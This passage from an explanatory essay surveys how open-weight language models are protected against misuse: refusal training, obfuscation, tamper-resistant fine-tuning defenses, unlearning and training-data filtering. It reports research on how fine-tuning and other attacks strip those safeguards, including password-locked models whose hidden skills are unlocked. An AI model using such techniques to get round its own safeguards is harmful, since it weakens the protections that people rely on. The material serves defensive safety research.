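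The method also works for linear functions of many variables, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extended it to polynomials. It needs no correctly labeled data, whereas learning a linear function of $n$ variables from scratch takes about $n$ examples. But small errors grow when Axel extends the line. In the example, if each answer is off by up to 0.1, the result can be off by 0.3. With $n$ variables, errors can grow by a factor of about $n$. For 1,000 variables, the basic version guarantees answers within 1 unit only if the original model is within 1/20,000 of a unit on nearly all inputs.

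Axel can produce an entire clean model for yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are close to a combination of a few simple patterns, as they are for shallow decision trees. An algorithm finds these patterns by querying Doris's model, and Axel then estimates the weight of each from his own data. The finished model is practically the same whether or not Doris's had a backdoor. Both methods require Axel to know roughly what kind of rule the correct answers follow. He may know this for a simple credit score, but not for the text that a language model should write.

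## Restrictions built into open-weight models

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and reverted to the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. The company also cannot monitor how people use the weights, and users can delete any filter that comes as a separate program. So the restriction has to be in the weights themselves, either as a trained refusal or as a gap in what the model learned, and it has to hold against users who can change every weight.

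### What obfuscation would add

Suppose Doris could obfuscate her model before publishing it. The definitions of obfuscation apply to a model as they do to any circuit, if its input consists of a prompt of limited length and the random numbers it uses to choose words.

If an open-weight model were obfuscated to meet the virtual black-box definition, someone with the weights could learn about a forbidden topic only what the model's permitted answers reveal, and editing out the refusal would not help. But "On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" (2001) proved that no general obfuscator can meet this definition, and nobody has built one that meets it for language models.

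The guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is about a pair of programs, so an argument that applies it to a model needs a second model for comparison. Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2013), in *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits*, made such an argument for ordinary software. Suppose a company wants to sell a cheaper version of its program without some of the features. Removing the code for those features takes time and can introduce bugs, while switching them off in the interface leaves the code where a buyer can find it. With iO, the company can switch the features off and obfuscate the result. Nobody can distinguish that from an obfuscated program whose developers removed the features at the start.

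The same reasoning extends to model weights, although this step follows from the definition and is not a published theorem. Let $R$ be a model that refuses certain requests, and let $N$ be a model of equal size that never had the forbidden capability. If $R(x)=N(x)$ for every input $x$, then no efficient attacker can tell $iO(R)$ from $iO(N)$.

Suppose Axel has an attack that extracts the capability from $iO(R)$ 90% of the time, meaning that it produces a program that passes an exam on the forbidden subject. Running the attack and grading the exam is an efficient test, so iO guarantees that the attack also succeeds about 90% of the time on $iO(N)$, a model that never had the capability. Axel may have trained the model on textbooks, for example, but he gained almost nothing from the forbidden knowledge in $R$.

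Suppose a cookbook program contains 1,000 recipes but refuses to print ten of them. A second program behaves identically but stores blocks of zeros in place of those ten. After obfuscation, a user cannot tell which program they have, so they cannot recover the ten recipes. They may still guess one that is a slight variation on a permitted recipe, as they could with the second program.

Doris could delete ten recipes from a cookbook, but nobody knows how to delete one subject cleanly from a neural network, which spreads what it has learned over billions of weights. The derivation only requires $N$ to exist, so Doris would not have to find it, but $N$ may not exist. If the permitted answers about biology depend on the same knowledge as the forbidden ones, every model of that size that gives the permitted answers may also contain the forbidden capability.

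### Why the derivation does not help today

$R$ would have to refuse every forbidden request, however someone phrases it, but real refusal training leaves exceptions. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) sent requests from three standard collections to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with ordinary refusal training. It gave harmful answers to between 5% and 13% of them before any attack. An obfuscator has to preserve these answers because they are part of what the model computes. A model without the knowledge could not give them, so $R$ and $N$ are not equivalent and iO guarantees nothing about the pair. Axel could also search for such exceptions with only oracle access.

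No obfuscator can handle a model of useful size either. The largest obfuscated program described earlier had about 62,000 gates. At 100 gates per multiplication, a model with 6.9 billion weights needs some 690 billion gates for every word it produces, about 11 million times as many. Casper and colleagues discuss a less ambitious option based on homomorphic encryption, in which the developer publishes an encrypted model and only the developer can encrypt inputs for it. Existing software can do this only for models with tens of millions of weights, and users would still need the developer's cooperation for every query. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that nobody has yet demonstrated mathematically verifiable security boundaries on a frontier-scale model.

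Even a fast obfuscator would defeat much of the purpose of open weights. People download them to adapt a model to their own data or to study how it works. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Axel could still run an obfuscated model privately on his own computer, but he would have no usable weights to inspect or fine-tune.

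Doris might try to build fine-tuning into the program, so that it accepts training examples along with a question and answers as the fine-tuned model would. The derivation would then require $R$ and $N$ to give the same answers after every possible course of training as well. If a model that already contains the knowledge relearns to use it faster than a model that never had it learns it, a short course of training would reveal the difference, and the derivation would no longer apply. Researchers have measured this difference in learning speed in unobfuscated models.

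### Removing a refusal

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and coauthors studied password-locked models, which they trained to do a task badly unless the prompt contained a password. Unlike the digital lockers described earlier, these models did not encrypt anything, so the hidden skill was still in the weights. Training on a few good examples without the password often restored the skill completely, and it could also unlock other skills. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites this work among several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning brought out hidden abilities.

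Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues proposed a defense called TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the model so that it still refuses afterward. The researchers reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights based on a batch of examples.

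Other researchers found such defenses weaker than their inventors had reported. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while the best result to survive testing by others is resistance to several hundred training steps. Part of the discrepancy arose because researchers used different attacks and measures of success.

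In February 2026, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues introduced a shared test in *TAMPERBENCH*. They applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defenses. Most of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful or harmless data, and one alters the model's internal signals while it runs. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. A grader then scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully, specifically and convincingly it complied.

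All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. TAR lowered one model's worst-case score by 0.12, but the model then answered only about 18% of the general knowledge questions correctly, down from 45%. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. In preliminary tests, two larger models were just as vulnerable. With only 64 harmful examples, a version of Llama with 70 billion weights reached a score of 0.93.

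Hossain and colleagues tested only whether models refuse, and most of their models had 8 billion weights or fewer. The full attack was much stronger than some defenses were designed for. When they limited it to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful, a tuned version of a defense called Booster lowered one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of Booster and TAR in this comparison.

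Results published by Kuo and colleagues in May 2026 help explain why. A model has usually learned harmful information already in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a vast amount of text, whereas defenses against fine-tuning are designed on the assumption that an attacker has to teach it. The researchers protected models with TAR and a similar defense, SEAM, then applied two simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The share of harmful requests that the models answered rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, because the defenses had strengthened refusal without removing the harmful knowledge.

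Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge from a model, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes evidence that they hide it instead, since fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. Unlearning therefore gives a model's owner little more protection than refusals do.

### Making the weights hard to train

Doris could also leave the knowledge in the model and try to stop Axel from fine-tuning it. Suppose one part of the network multiplies its input by 3. She replaces it with two parts, one that multiplies by 3 million and one that multiplies by a millionth, so the output stays the same. If training then changes the second number by 0.001, the output shifts by 3,000 times the input. The same change to the original 3 would have shifted it by only 0.001 times the input. Training makes many small changes like this, so it wrecks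 the model unless Axel makes them extremely small, in which case the computer may round them away.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, developed this idea into a defense called SpecDef. With strong enough scaling, it made fine-tuning fail at every training speed they tried and left the model's normal performance almost unchanged. They then proved that an attacker who understands the defense can undo it. In the simplest case, Axel multiplies the two parts back together. More generally, if the largest scaling in the network is $M$, he can spread it over $k$ layers and reduce it to

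$$M^{1/k}.$$

With $M$ equal to a million and $k=3$, the scaling falls to 100, while the model grows only in proportion to $k$. In a test on a small language model, undoing a scaling of 10 million required about ten times as many weights but increased the time per training step only from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Under standard assumptions about the network, the theorem covers every defense that works by slowing training in this way.

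Rosati and colleagues also retested ten earlier defenses by training the protected models to pass a biology exam. At the highest training speed they used, an ordinary Llama model needed about 10 steps to score 60%. Models with the nine defenses applied after pretraining needed between 20 and 66 steps. The tenth model, from *Deep Ignorance*, needed 126 steps. Its developers had left the relevant texts out of its training data. The comparison is only rough because this was a different and less capable model than Llama.

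### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Without an obfuscator that makes a model that refuses to reveal knowledge equivalent to one that never had it, Doris can try to produce a model without that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with different amounts of filtering applied to the training data.

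First, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on sensitive subjects. A simple program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker filter passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a trained classifier, which restored about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

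To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public exam on weapons-related biology considered safe to publish. The multiple-choice version is partly guessable, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore removed every question that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also wrote a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance, while their performance on unrelated subjects did not decline.

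They then fine-tuned the models on the sensitive papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best defenses added after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text.

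A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research papers and included the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models did well because they had learned to read biology, even if they had not learned these particular facts. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. Obfuscation would not solve the problem, because it preserves the model's function, which includes using information in the prompt. The problem matters less if the attacker already has the documents and could read them without the model's help.

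Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of restriction. Models trained without toxic text do not consistently resist producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that helping with advanced biology requires precise facts found in only a small part of the training data, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without special knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss. They think the details of the filter may matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish enough information to compare attempts.

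The experiments used models that were weaker than other open models of their size, and they tested only factual knowledge, which is a small part of what someone would need to make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a better attack might succeed sooner.

### How quickly an ignorant model learns

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing all information about a task from a model does not guarantee that the model will learn the task slowly. For example, a very small model multiplies its input by a single weight $w$, and the correct answer is always twice the input. Doris sets $w$ to 0, so the model always outputs 0 and contains no information about the rule. Axel trains it on one example, with input 1 and correct answer 2, using the squared error $\tfrac12(w-2)^2$. The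 slope of the error at $w=0$ is $-2$, so a single training step of size 1 moves $w$ to 2, the correct value.

A large network may have learned from permitted texts to recognize everything that matters about a biological question, and lack only the last connection to the answer. According to the derivation for obfuscated models, a refusal would be as good as ignorance, but Doris has gained little if that connection is easy to add.

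Rosati and colleagues also reexamined two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, one filtered and one unfiltered. They rescaled some of the weights in a way that leaves every answer unchanged but affects how fast the model learns, then trained the models briefly on WMDP-Bio questions. After 293 steps, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
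| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

They conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found is an artifact of how the weights happened to be scaled, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. Rescaling removes the filtered model's disadvantage on the questions it trained on, but the filtered model is still six points behind on new questions. With only three runs per model and a spread of about five points for the filtered model, that gap could reflect either chance or missing knowledge. An attacker would also choose the best scaling for either model, so a fair comparison should rescale the unfiltered model to speed it up as well. The attack was much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance* and used exam questions instead of papers. Still, the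 experiment shows that counting steps under one fixed attack is an unreliable way to measure a defense.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering. They used some of the removed documents to push the model away from the unwanted subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting these documents. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge they used medicine, and they counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to make a model as good at predicting such papers as one trained without any filter:

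| Method | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Removing individual tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

With suppression, the attack on the larger model took about 20 times as long as with document filtering alone, compared with three times as long on the smallest model. Suppression reduced the model's general abilities only slightly. After a longer attack, though, the suppressed models did no worse on medical exam questions than the models with token filtering.

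The two million tokens the attacker needed are still only 0.01% of the about 20 billion that the larger model trained on, and a single modern processor could get through them in a minute or two. The document filter failed after 100,000 tokens here, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 300 million, probably in part because the two experiments measure different things. A model can quickly learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers and still not know the rare facts that an exam tests.

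It is also unclear how well these methods will work on much larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that in models with 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token removal as to undo unlearning. But for every method tested, the attack became smaller relative to the original training as models grew. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests of suppression, the attack on the largest model took more tokens than the attack on the smallest, but they came to about 0.010% of the original training, compared with 0.017% for the smallest. Their largest model had only about a billion weights, while leading open-weight models have hundreds of times as many.

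### Whether raising the cost is worthwhile

Enough training on enough data will undo any of these safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that a defense can at most make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Researchers disagree about whether even that is realistic.

O'Brien and colleagues expect that attackers who try to undo such restrictions through further training will find the data harder to get than the computing power. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, or roughly $100 at an assumed price of $3 an hour for each, so someone who can run 100 training steps can also run several thousand. The datasets and exams for the WMDP benchmark cost more than $200,000 to create, and they cover only material that is safe to publish. Collecting truly dangerous texts would require rare expertise, and a group that could do it might not need the model.

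This argument applies to missing knowledge but much less to refusals. To remove a refusal, the attacker only has to train the model to comply. The 64 examples that were enough for the 70-billion-weight Llama did not have to supply any missing knowledge.

Casper and colleagues are more doubtful. They note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they consider it unclear whether collecting data is a serious obstacle. Stephen Casper and Kyle O'Brien are the first two names on both papers, so the more hopeful and more doubtful views come partly from the same people. However much the work costs, only one person has to do it, because anyone can copy the result, as with cracked software. Thousands of language models with deliberately removed safeguards are already in circulation. An attacker can also start from whichever model is easiest to change, so filtering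 one model achieves little if an equally capable unfiltered one is available.

In their February paper, Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to break the model, from security, where somebody is. They think higher costs help with safety but deter only attackers with little skill or money, not a government that wants a weapon.

The evidence for the safety benefit is fairly good. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents can accidentally weaken its refusals. Booster helped when only 2% of the training data was harmful, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did not regain the missing knowledge when trained on Wikipedia text.

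The argument that restrictions make misuse harder for deliberate attackers rests mainly on how much effort it takes to get the training data they would need, and nobody has measured that effort for a real threat. O'Brien and colleagues say that the relationship between the effort of building a dangerous dataset and the effect of training on it is not well understood.
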